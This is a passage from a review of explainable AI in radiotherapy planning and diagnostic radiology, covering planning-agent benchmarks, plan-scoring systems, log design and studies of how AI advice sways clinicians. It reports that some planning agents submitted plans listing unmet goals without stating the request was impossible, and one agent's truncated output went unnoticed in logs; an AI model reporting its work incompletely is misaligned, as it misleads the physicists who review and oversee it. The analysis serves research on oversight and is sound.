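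Sometimes the anatomy is enough to prove that no plan can meet all the dose goals. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) presents a benchmark for planning agents, built from public head-and-neck cases. Some tasks contain two goals that conflict because the target and the mandible overlap. In one patient, the two structures share 631 voxels. The target goal requires at least 53.15 Gy in all but 286 of the target's voxels. The mandible goal allows more than 47.75 Gy in at most 3 of the mandible's voxels. Even if all 286 exceptions fall in the shared region, the other 345 shared voxels need at least 53.15 Gy, so no plan can meet both goals.

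In general, if $O$ voxels overlap, the target goal allows $m$ voxels to fall short, and the organ goal allows $n$ voxels to exceed its limit, then no plan can meet both goals when

$$O>m+n$$

and the dose the target needs is higher than the dose the organ allows. The proof doesn't depend on the optimiser or its settings. It also ignores the limits of the treatment machine, but those could only make the goals harder to meet. If the inequality doesn't hold, the goals may still be incompatible for another reason.

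A stored plan can prove the opposite. For 25 patients, Nusrat and Thind tightened the goals but kept a plan that met all the firm ones. They then gave these tasks to four planning systems. Every system submitted a plan each time, and 24% of the plans missed a firm goal that the stored plan had met. For the scripted planner, running each optimisation up to ten times longer didn't fix the problem, so the fault lay in the objectives it had chosen. The plans came with a correct list of unmet goals, which a physicist could easily have taken as a sign that the goals were out of reach. (The stored plans ignore machine limits too, so a real machine might not be able to deliver them.)

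The table shows how often each system stopped and asked for review when a request was impossible. The language model was GPT-5.6 Terra.

| System | Required organ missing | Goals contradict each other on paper | Goals conflict because of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning script | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Script with hand-written arithmetic checks | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Language model reviews the request, then the script plans | 100% | 100% | 50% |
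| Language model does all the planning | 100% | 97% | 25% |

The last column covers only ten patients, so its percentages are rough. The case summary contained the numbers for the overlap calculation, but the language model often didn't use them. In all 15 cases it missed, the full agent ran three optimisations and submitted a plan with an accurate list of unmet goals, but the list left out the reason, which was that the request was impossible. The voxel count takes a few lines of code, so planning software should probably run it before any agent starts. The arithmetic checks did well partly because Nusrat and Thind wrote them for these particular conflicts, and the checks wouldn't catch others.

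### The Mayo Clinic's plan scores

A reviewer can also judge a plan by comparing it with earlier ones. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans*, describe a system that does this at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Its archive holds plans from clinical trials for cancers of the head and neck, prostate, breast and lung. For each new plan, it follows these steps:

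1. It divides each DVH value that the trial protocol requires by the protocol's limit and multiplies by 100. A dose of 13 Gy with a limit of 26 Gy becomes 50.
2. It combines the $n$ results $s_i$ into a geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2\cdots s_n)^{1/n}$. The plan's percentile is the rank of this score among earlier plans under the same protocol.
3. To estimate the percentile of a new plan, it fetches the four earlier plans with the closest geometric means and ranks them by how similar their individual values are.
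4. It reports the percentile of the most similar plan, and a weighted average and a weighted median of all four.
5. A separate program lists every limit that the plan breaks.
6. A language model, Llama 4, calls these tools and writes a short summary of the results.

This is retrieval-augmented generation with past plans instead of documents. In every test, the percentiles and broken limits in the summary matched the tools' output exactly. This is an advantage because a reader can trace each number to a calculation that doesn't involve the language model. Ding and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, recommend keeping calculations separate from the language model in clinical software generally.

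The 100% agreement shows that the language model copied the numbers correctly, but it can't show that the percentile reflects the quality of the plan. Cui and colleagues leave the comparison with oncologists' judgement to future studies.

The accuracy of the percentile estimates is also less impressive than it looks. The most similar plan's percentile was always within 5 points of the correct value, with an average error of 1.7 points. But the geometric mean determines the percentile, and the system preselects plans with nearly the same geometric mean, so their percentiles could hardly be far off. The software could find the percentile directly by looking up where the new score falls in the archive. Cui and colleagues also tuned the retrieval settings on the same 62 plans they used for the test.

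The tuned system gave 98.3% of the ranking weight to the normalised dose values, 1.3% to the raw values, and 0.4% to the similarity of the text descriptions. A "similar" plan is therefore one with similar dose figures. The earlier patient may have had a tumour of a different size or in a different position, so the match can't show that a lower organ dose was possible for the new patient.

The paper's plan counts are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 614 plans, but the figures for the four cancer sites add up to 623, and the 579 archived plans and 62 test plans add up to 641. A percentile depends on which plans are in the archive, so a hospital would need a correct list to reproduce a score.

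Cui and colleagues score each plan by the geometric mean of its organ doses, expressed as percentages of their limits, so lower scores are better. A few made-up plans show that low values for other organs can hide a single large violation, although Cui and colleagues say they chose the geometric mean because it prevents this.

| Four organ doses (% of limit) | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Limits broken |
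|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 120, 40, 40, 40 | 60 | 52.6 | 1 |
| 120, 120, 120, 0 | 90 | 1.1 | 3 |

The second plan breaks a limit but scores better than the first, because a geometric mean reacts strongly to unusually low values but not to high ones. In the third plan, a single zero almost cancels the effect of three violations. The system adds 0.000001 to each value so that the score is not exactly zero. Zeros can easily occur because one required value is the share of the heart that receives at least 50 Gy. The separate check in step 5 detects the broken limits in the second and third plans, so it is the most important part of the summary for safety.

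All the values that Cui and colleagues list for their protocols concern healthy tissue. If the score uses only these, giving the tumour too low a dose could improve a plan's percentile.

### What SAGE wrote and what it did

In the study of SAGE, the radiosurgery agent, Nusrat and colleagues had a second language model, Llama 3.1-70B, plan treatment for the same 41 patients. Unlike the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Llama doesn't write out intermediate steps. Its plans had a median target coverage of 96.2%, slightly lower than QwQ's plans and the clinical plans. With both models, coverage was at least 95% for every patient.

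The QwQ plans didn't differ significantly from the clinical plans in coverage, maximum dose, conformity or how steeply the dose fell outside the target, but the study didn't formally test whether the plans were equivalent. The QwQ plans gave less dose to the right cochlea (p = 0.022) but not to the left. If careful deliberation had protected the cochlea, the left side should have benefited too. Nusrat and colleagues suggest that the positions of the tumours, the beam angles copied from the clinical plans, or chance could explain the difference.

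They also looked for signs of deliberation in the text the models produced while SAGE planned and refined the treatments. A program counted words and phrases in six categories.

| Category | Examples of what the program counted | QwQ | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the problem | "first", "then", "next" | 537 | 0 |
| Checking constraints | "would exceed", "checking whether" | 457 | 0 |
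| Self-correction | "instead", "reverting" | 735 | 0 |
| Calculation | "fraction", "greater than" | 1,162 | 49 |
| Weighing trade-offs | "balance", "versus" | 609 | 7 |
| Predicting effects | "will cause", "expected to" | 1,888 | 58 |

Nusrat and colleagues present this text as an auditable log of the planning. The counts only weakly support that, because a model that writes more will use more of almost any phrase, and the totals aren't adjusted for length. "Would exceed" counts as a constraint check even if the model got the dose wrong or didn't use the result. The researchers checked a random tenth of the program's classifications by hand but don't report how many were correct.

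The counts also can't show that the text caused the plan. Llama's plans met the coverage goal with almost none of these phrases, so the phrases weren't necessary for that. Any advantage QwQ has could come from differences in the models' makers, sizes or training, as Nusrat and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would use one model with its written reasoning switched on and off.

A tester could check the connection from the text to the dose in two parts. To see whether the text affects the settings, the tester could change "lower the priority of the ring around the target" to "raise the priority of the ring around the target" and check whether the model proposes different numbers. Researchers have tried the same kind of edit on written diagnoses. The effect of the settings on the dose is much easier to isolate, because the optimiser is a separate program that never receives the text.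 The tester can restore one priority to its old value, run the optimiser again and measure how the dose changes.

### Failures in the logs

Nusrat and Thind also examined the logs of 39 newer SAGE runs that used QwQ, covering 31 patients. The agent met every goal in 35 runs, and 28 of those needed only one dose calculation. The other four runs used all ten attempts, and each had one goal that the agent never met.

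In all 88 replies, the agent named exactly the goals that had failed in the figures it had received. But its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for a physicist, so it kept trying. For one patient, it was instructed to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts, but the dose failed ten times and the agent never wrote this.

The log shows that SAGE gave the model the results of at most three previous attempts and never the number of the current one, so the model couldn't have applied the rule reliably. On the seventh attempt, it discussed the rule, counted the three attempts it had received and decided to wait. Without a record of the model's input, someone reading the reply might blame the model's judgement.

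Another run failed in a way that a reader couldn't detect from the final dose figures. On the ninth attempt, the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first objective reached Eclipse. The optimiser couldn't run, so SAGE calculated no dose on the ninth or tenth attempt and repeated the figures from the eighth. A log therefore has to record separately what the model proposed, what the planning system received, and whether it calculated a new dose.

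### Other planning agents

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 20 head-and-neck patients, with and without an explanation in the prompt of how Eclipse's optimiser behaves. The maximum dose to the spinal cord and a 5 mm margin around it averaged 44.5 Gy with the explanation and 48.9 Gy without it, compared with 44.9 Gy in the clinical plans. A reviewer may therefore need the exact prompt to explain a high cord dose. A reviewer may also need the prompt for the agents that Wei and colleagues tested on 35 patients with cervical cancer. Ding and colleagues report that those agents learned how to adjust a plan from five example cases in the prompt.

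RadOncGym provides some evidence on whether an agent needs the details it cites. Its agent adjusts 12 weights that balance the target and the organs. For each case, the agent can make up to 16 proposals and request only three full optimisations. A fast program estimates the effect of each proposal. Miao and colleagues tested it on 60 patients with ten predicted doses each. With GPT-5.6 Sol, plans broke their clinical limits by an average of 0.61 Gy less than plans with equal weights. The best conventional search with the same number of proposals and full optimisations achieved a reduction of 0.24 Gy, though another search reached 0.48 Gy when it could make 64 proposals.

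Miao and colleagues then gave the agent only one overall score, without the results for individual organs, and fixed when the full optimisations took place. The improvement was still 0.59 Gy. If the full agent writes that it raised a weight because the left salivary gland was over its limit, that may be true, but on average the results for individual organs improved the plans very little. The log also has to record whether each figure came from the fast estimate or from a full optimisation.

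In other systems, part of the explanation is a person's request. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system in which an automatic module makes a first plan and a language model refines it according to a physician's instructions. If the physician asked for more protection of the larynx, that request best explains why the larynx dose fell. The system doesn't yet use robust optimisation, which protects a plan against small errors in the patient's position or in how far the protons travel, so even a plan with a complete trace isn't ready for a patient.

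### Surgical plans

SAGE, RadOncGym and the other agents described above all plan radiation, so their results can't show how well software explains a surgical plan. Geometric explanations are the most likely to carry over to surgery. Suppose software proposes a straight path for a biopsy needle to a tumour deep in the brain. It can record the outlines of the blood vessels, the distance from each possible path to the nearest vessel, and the rule that ranked the paths. If the surgeon asks why the needle doesn't enter further forward, the software can show that this path would pass 1.5 mm from a vessel, closer than the surgeon's 3 mm minimum, and anyone with the scan can measure that distance again.

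Other parts of a surgical plan are harder to recompute. No formula as exact as $d=Ax$ predicts the bleeding or lost function that will result from a surgical path. The brain can also shift when the surgeon opens the skull, and the surgeon may change the plan after finding a vessel that the scan didn't show. The trace therefore needs a second part, recorded during the operation, showing where the surgeon departed from the plan and why. Without it, a later reviewer can't tell whether the plan or the change caused a complication. Whether to remove more of a tumour at the risk of weakening a hand depends on what the patient will accept, so the record should name the people who made that decision.

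### A log entry for one optimisation step

The entry below uses the last step of one of the 39 SAGE runs that Nusrat and Thind examined. Over four attempts, the share of the target that received the full dose rose from 22% to 61%, then 88%, then 97%. The doses, priorities and software settings are real. Items marked with an asterisk are made up to show what else a hospital should record. The "rings" are shells around the target in which the optimiser limits the dose.

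| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Patient 4, attempt 4 of at most 10 |
| Outlines | Version 2, approved by the oncologist* |
| Prescription | 21 Gy in one session |
| Goals | More than 95% of the target at 21 Gy; maximum doses below 26.5 Gy (target), 12.5 Gy (brainstem) and 8 Gy (optic chiasm); less than 10 cm³ of healthy brain at 12 Gy |
| Language model | QwQ-32B, temperature 0.6, no fixed random seed |
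| Planning system | Eclipse 16.1, dose algorithm AAA 16.1.2, 1.25 mm grid |
| Input to the model | Exact prompt, including the attempt number and all earlier results* |
| Dose before | Target coverage 87.97%, target maximum 23.61 Gy, brainstem 1.59 Gy, optic chiasm 0.061 Gy, healthy brain at 12 Gy 3.32 cm³ |
| Unmet goal | Target coverage |
| Proposed priorities | Target minimum dose stays at 300; target maximum dose falls from 50 to 35; rings fall to 18–25; organs stay at 20 |
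| Priorities received by Eclipse | Same as proposed |
| New dose calculated? | Yes |
| Dose after | Target coverage 96.62%, target maximum 25.66 Gy, brainstem 0.91 Gy, optic chiasm 0.057 Gy, healthy brain at 12 Gy 3.79 cm³ |
| Cost of the change | Target maximum up 2.05 Gy; healthy brain at 12 Gy up 0.47 cm³ |
| Why healthy brain did not get less | Attempt 3 kept it to 3.32 cm³ but left coverage at 88%. Other settings might do better; nobody has proved a lower limit |
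| Model's stated reason | "Coverage is too low, so I will relax the rings."* Influence on the settings not tested* |
| Reason for stopping | Fixed rule: all five goals met |
| Review | Independent dose calculation agrees within 1%; physicist accepts the plan; name and time* |

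## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

The last row of that log records a physicist accepting the plan. Even with a complete and faithful log, she may accept a bad plan or return a good one, and only an experiment with people can show whether the log helps. Most such experiments use scans instead of plans, because a biopsy or later follow-up can show which reading of a scan was right.

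### Two rates instead of one

Adherence means accepting the AI's advice, and overriding means rejecting it. Either can be a mistake, so researchers need two rates: $a$, the share of right advice that readers follow, and $o$, the share of wrong advice that they override. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases and there are only two possible answers, the readers' accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)o$$

Accuracy alone can't distinguish an explanation that helps clinicians judge an AI's advice from one that makes them agree with it more often. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and clinicians follow 85% of its right advice and override 50% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 68% + 10% = 78%. If an explanation makes the AI more convincing, so that they follow 95% of its right advice but override only 30% of its wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 76% + 6% = 82%, even though they now follow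 70% of its wrong advice instead of 50%.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice without enough independent checking. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong advice that readers follow. This somewhat overstates the bias, because some readers would have made the same mistake without any advice.

### How much harm wrong advice does

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a category that AI had purportedly suggested (RSNA, 2023). The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

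According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, the least experienced readers chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't measure how either group would have performed without AI advice. Accuracy dropped even though the screen also displayed a heatmap.

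In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen many cases that the program got wrong: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked.

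For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) to 39% (between five and six). This is stronger evidence of harm than the Cologne figures because the same readers had found more of these cancers without help.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these healthy women without AI and 39% with it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The program put three marks on that mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of both results.

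The researchers suspect that readers searched less carefully when the AI didn't mark the cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes them on "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The eye-tracking data fit this, but the changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. A 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers, so some readers probably looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw.

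In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This narrower search can help when the AI marks the cancer, but it can also make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer that the AI didn't mark.

### GPT-4's written explanations

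An explanation might give the reader a reason to doubt wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

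The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Of those three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

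| | No AI | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the advice | none | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | none | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
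| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that received the diagnosis alone (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list (p = 0.004).

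In the last row of the table, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step text, 30.6% with little or no explanation, and 80.0% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice when the AI is wrong, but the text looks protective only when compared with the list.

Radiologists followed correct AI diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained an error (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). This didn't harm the diagnosis, but radiologists who were checking the steps should have become more doubtful. The two rates come from different cases, so the cases with flawed explanations may have been easier.

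The advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to come almost entirely from cases where GPT-4 was right. Its step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the diagnosis alone. Combining the rows for right and wrong explanations, radiologists followed right diagnoses about 92.4% of the time with step-by-step text and 88.9% without it. The share of all cases in which they received a right diagnosis and followed it therefore differed by

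$$0.80\times0.924-0.75\times0.889\approx0.072$$

or 7.2 points, the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. More than half of this comes from the one extra case that GPT-4 got right. The rest comes from radiologists following right advice more often, and better detection of wrong advice adds practically nothing.

Spitzer and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in all three formats. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step text. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They note that this comparison excludes the cases where the formats differed most. It is also small, since the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases.

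Another analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. Step-by-step text still did better than both other formats, so the format itself may have some effect. But when the researchers also adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, its advantage over the diagnosis alone was only borderline significant (p = 0.081), and its advantage over the list could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.325). With about 25 radiologists per group, a few unusually good ones in one group can noticeably change the results.

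GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made the radiologists agree with it more often would tend to raise their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect on whether radiologists overrode GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. That can't be the only reason, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists may have treated the order as a ranking by probability, although the model doesn't calculate one.

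### Heatmaps next to altered advice

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect when the AI's advice was wrong. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI, the second with its BI-RADS-like recommendation, and the third with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category.

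For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before they decided. For the other half, they recorded their own reading first and could then revise it. The researchers call it anchoring when a reader abandons a correct first reading for the AI's wrong one. (Anchoring usually means staying too close to the first piece of information one receives.) AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives these counts:

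| | AI without heatmaps | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Saw wrong advice first and followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Read first, then switched to wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the unaltered cases, the readers' accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the heatmaps didn't seem to make them distrust all of the AI's output.

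How far this result applies to real software depends on where the heatmaps came from. If the model rates a mass as suspicious and the researchers change the recommendation to "probably benign", a heatmap from the unaltered model may still show a bright patch on the mass, and readers can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong. In a deployed system, the same network produces the rating and the heatmap, so both reflect the same mistake and there is no mismatch. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't say whether the researchers altered the heatmaps to fit the altered advice. If they didn't, the experiment shows that readers notice a contradiction, and heatmaps would probably help much less with a model's own errors.

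The order of the sessions is another problem, because the heatmaps always came last. By the third session, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice and had worked through 200 cases with an AI that was often wrong. They may have followed it less because they had learned not to trust it. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session would have separated this effect from the effect of the heatmaps.

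A repeated reading without AI also helps, because readers change their minds even when nothing else changes. The four radiologists in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* twice classified 200 images of breast lesions without AI, six weeks apart. The differences between the two readings measure their ordinary inconsistency, which researchers can compare with any change that follows the AI's advice.

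The statistics are also puzzling. An odds ratio compares the odds of following wrong advice with and without heatmaps, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. From the counts for advice seen first, it is

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115}\approx0.38$$

The researchers' adjusted model gives a weaker effect, with an odds ratio of 0.56, which would mean that heatmaps reduced the rate from 36.1% to about 24% instead of 17.8%. Adjusting for differences between individual readers and cases normally moves an odds ratio further from 1, so the model must differ in some other way. Its confidence interval, 0.44 to 0.71, is also about half as wide as these 360 decisions would normally produce. The model may have included other decisions or used a different outcome.

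Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning who saw heatmaps. They asked 457 hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. Some of the AI advice they received came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over.

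Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI advice raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with heatmaps, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. So heatmaps prevented at most a small part of the loss in accuracy from biased advice. These clinicians weren't specialists in reading images, which may be why the heatmaps didn't help them notice the bias. Still, this result deserves more weight than the one from six radiologists, because the study had far more participants and used random assignment.

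### Marked regions and prototype images

An explanation's format can also change how quickly people agree with the AI. Researchers tested this in 2022 with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, then received advice that supposedly came from an AI called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six of the eight X-rays. Half of the study conditions used region-based explanations, with boxes around the abnormal areas. The other half used prototype explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's.

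ChestAId was not a real system, and radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation. The results therefore show how people respond to plausible explanations, but not how they respond to faithful ones.

When the AI's advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with prototypes. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% and 26.1% correctly, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, and agreed with it faster even when it was wrong. The boxes apparently made the advice easier to accept, which helped because the advice was usually right.

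When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if ChestAId's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Perhaps non-radiologists relied on the AI only when its stated confidence was high, while radiologists needed help only with the less obvious cases. However, the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so it is hard to separate the effect of the confidence figure from that of the box's precision.

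### Advice split by type of data

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people judge an AI's advice better when they can also see the parts behind it. Their 240 participants in Germany and Austria had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. None took part as clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional car dealers.

Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car from its photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw the separate verdicts the model reached from the photographs alone and from the details alone, and some received written explanations. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

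| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict and its explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Participants who saw the full display made the best decisions overall but caught the fewest AI errors. They agreed with the AI more often, so at the observed rates, the full display leads to better decisions than the overall verdict alone only if the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. Across all groups, written explanations improved decisions by a small but statistically significant amount. Separate verdicts brought a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

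When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them led participants to follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference to either rate. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the same model had produced both verdicts and could make the same mistake twice. The size of the drop in overriding is uncertain because the set contained only eight cars on which the verdicts agreed and the overall advice was wrong.

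Radiologists know much more about scans than ordinary buyers know about cars, so they might make better use of a disagreement. But a diagnostic system that shows "image: pneumonia" and "health record: pneumonia" could well create the same false impression that there are two independent sources.

### Whether the reader can see the mistake

The experiments used different kinds of wrong advice, some much easier to detect than others. An explanation can expose a mistake only if part of it conflicts with something the reader can see or already knows. For example, a heatmap might contradict an altered rating, or a sentence might describe a mass in the left eye when the scan shows it in the right.

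When the AI misses a cancer, it draws no mark, so the reader has no explanation to check and may take the unmarked area as a sign that the AI classified it as normal. The British readers did worst on these cases. Better explanations of marks wouldn't have helped them, because the missed cancers had no marks.

A biased model is a harder test of a heatmap than an altered recommendation is, because the reader has to notice that the highlighted area makes no medical sense and conclude from this that the diagnosis is unreliable. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. This warning is more cautious than the result of his own experiment and fits the evidence as a whole better.

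In the GPT-4 experiment, errors in the step-by-step text barely affected the radiologists, even though this should be the easiest kind of explanation to check because it makes many separate claims. The radiologists may have been reading for the conclusion, or the errors may have been too minor to change their minds. The cases also came with only one or two images, so a radiologist who doubted a claim couldn't check it against the rest of the scan.

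### Experience and the order of reading

In both mammography experiments that altered the AI's advice, wrong advice misled the most experienced radiologists less than the least experienced, but it still misled them. In Cologne, accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice for the least experienced group, and 37 points lower for the most experienced. In Milan, when radiologists saw the wrong advice first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with them. Each of these Milan groups had two people, so the difference between them may reflect individuals more than experience.

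Less experienced readers also have more to gain when the AI is right, as the least experienced breast ultrasound readers did with MUP-Net's prototypes. The same readers can therefore benefit most from an AI on average and suffer most from its errors.

Pesapane's experiment gives little support to his sensible advice that residents form their own reading before they open the AI's. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and switched to it in 33.9% of cases after recording their own reading. The 33.9% figure may understate the problem, because only readers who started with the right answer could be counted as switching away from it. The physicians who received ChestAId's advice had also opened the X-ray first, and most still got the diagnosis wrong when the advice was wrong.

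Reading first has another advantage. If the software saves the first reading before it shows the advice, a hospital can count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, and how often they did the opposite. Spitzer and colleagues also cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnosis only if doctors received them before forming their own view. Early advice may help more when it's right and do more harm when it's wrong, so the best order would depend on how accurate the AI is.

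The experiments also contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 British cases, and the Milan researchers altered 30% of the advice in a set where half the mammograms showed cancer. Readers who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious. In ordinary screening, weeks of good advice could make them less careful, or they might learn the AI's weaknesses well enough to catch its errors. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser raises the first possibility, suggesting that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

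Readers' impressions of an explanation don't reliably show whether it helps them. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment rated all three formats about equally helpful, although those with the list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as the others. The physicians in the ChestAId experiment didn't rate boxes as significantly more useful than prototypes, even though they were faster with boxes and, when the advice was right, more accurate.

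## What clinicians ask of an explanation

The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment liked all three formats about equally, although one misled them far more than the others. Asking clinicians what they want therefore can't tell us which explanation is best, but it shows which explanations they would use on a busy day and what they would check with them. Researchers have mostly asked radiologists, less often radiotherapy staff, and hardly ever the physicians who order the scans.

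### Wishes about a single case

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand and ten experts who work on medical imaging AI. The radiologists had all used AI for chest X-rays for four years. They mainly wanted a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding. The interviewers had asked about both by name, which probably made the radiologists more likely to mention them.

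Radiologists wanted each heatmap labelled with its finding, and wanted to switch it on and off over the original image. Some wanted to know why the software had flagged something, for example whether it had found a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. One warned that software without the patient's history can wrongly suggest tuberculosis. Another said she would trust the AI more if it explained how it reached its answer, but warned against filling the screen with information.

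Several clinicians described the same routine. They read the X-ray, form a diagnosis, look at the AI's output, and return to the image to compare the two. If the output matches their diagnosis, they are done, so they mostly need an explanation when it differs.

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, studied how much detail radiologists want. Ten nuclear medicine radiologists from eight UK institutions each staged three lung cancers, judging the size of the tumour and how far it had spread. A mock AI suggested a stage for each case and gave a different kind of explanation each time. The ratings below are medians out of 5, and the last column covers the nine radiologists who ranked all three explanations.

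| Explanation | Willingness to adopt | Usefulness | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Plot of general patterns the AI had learned | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Decision tree showing the staging rules | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

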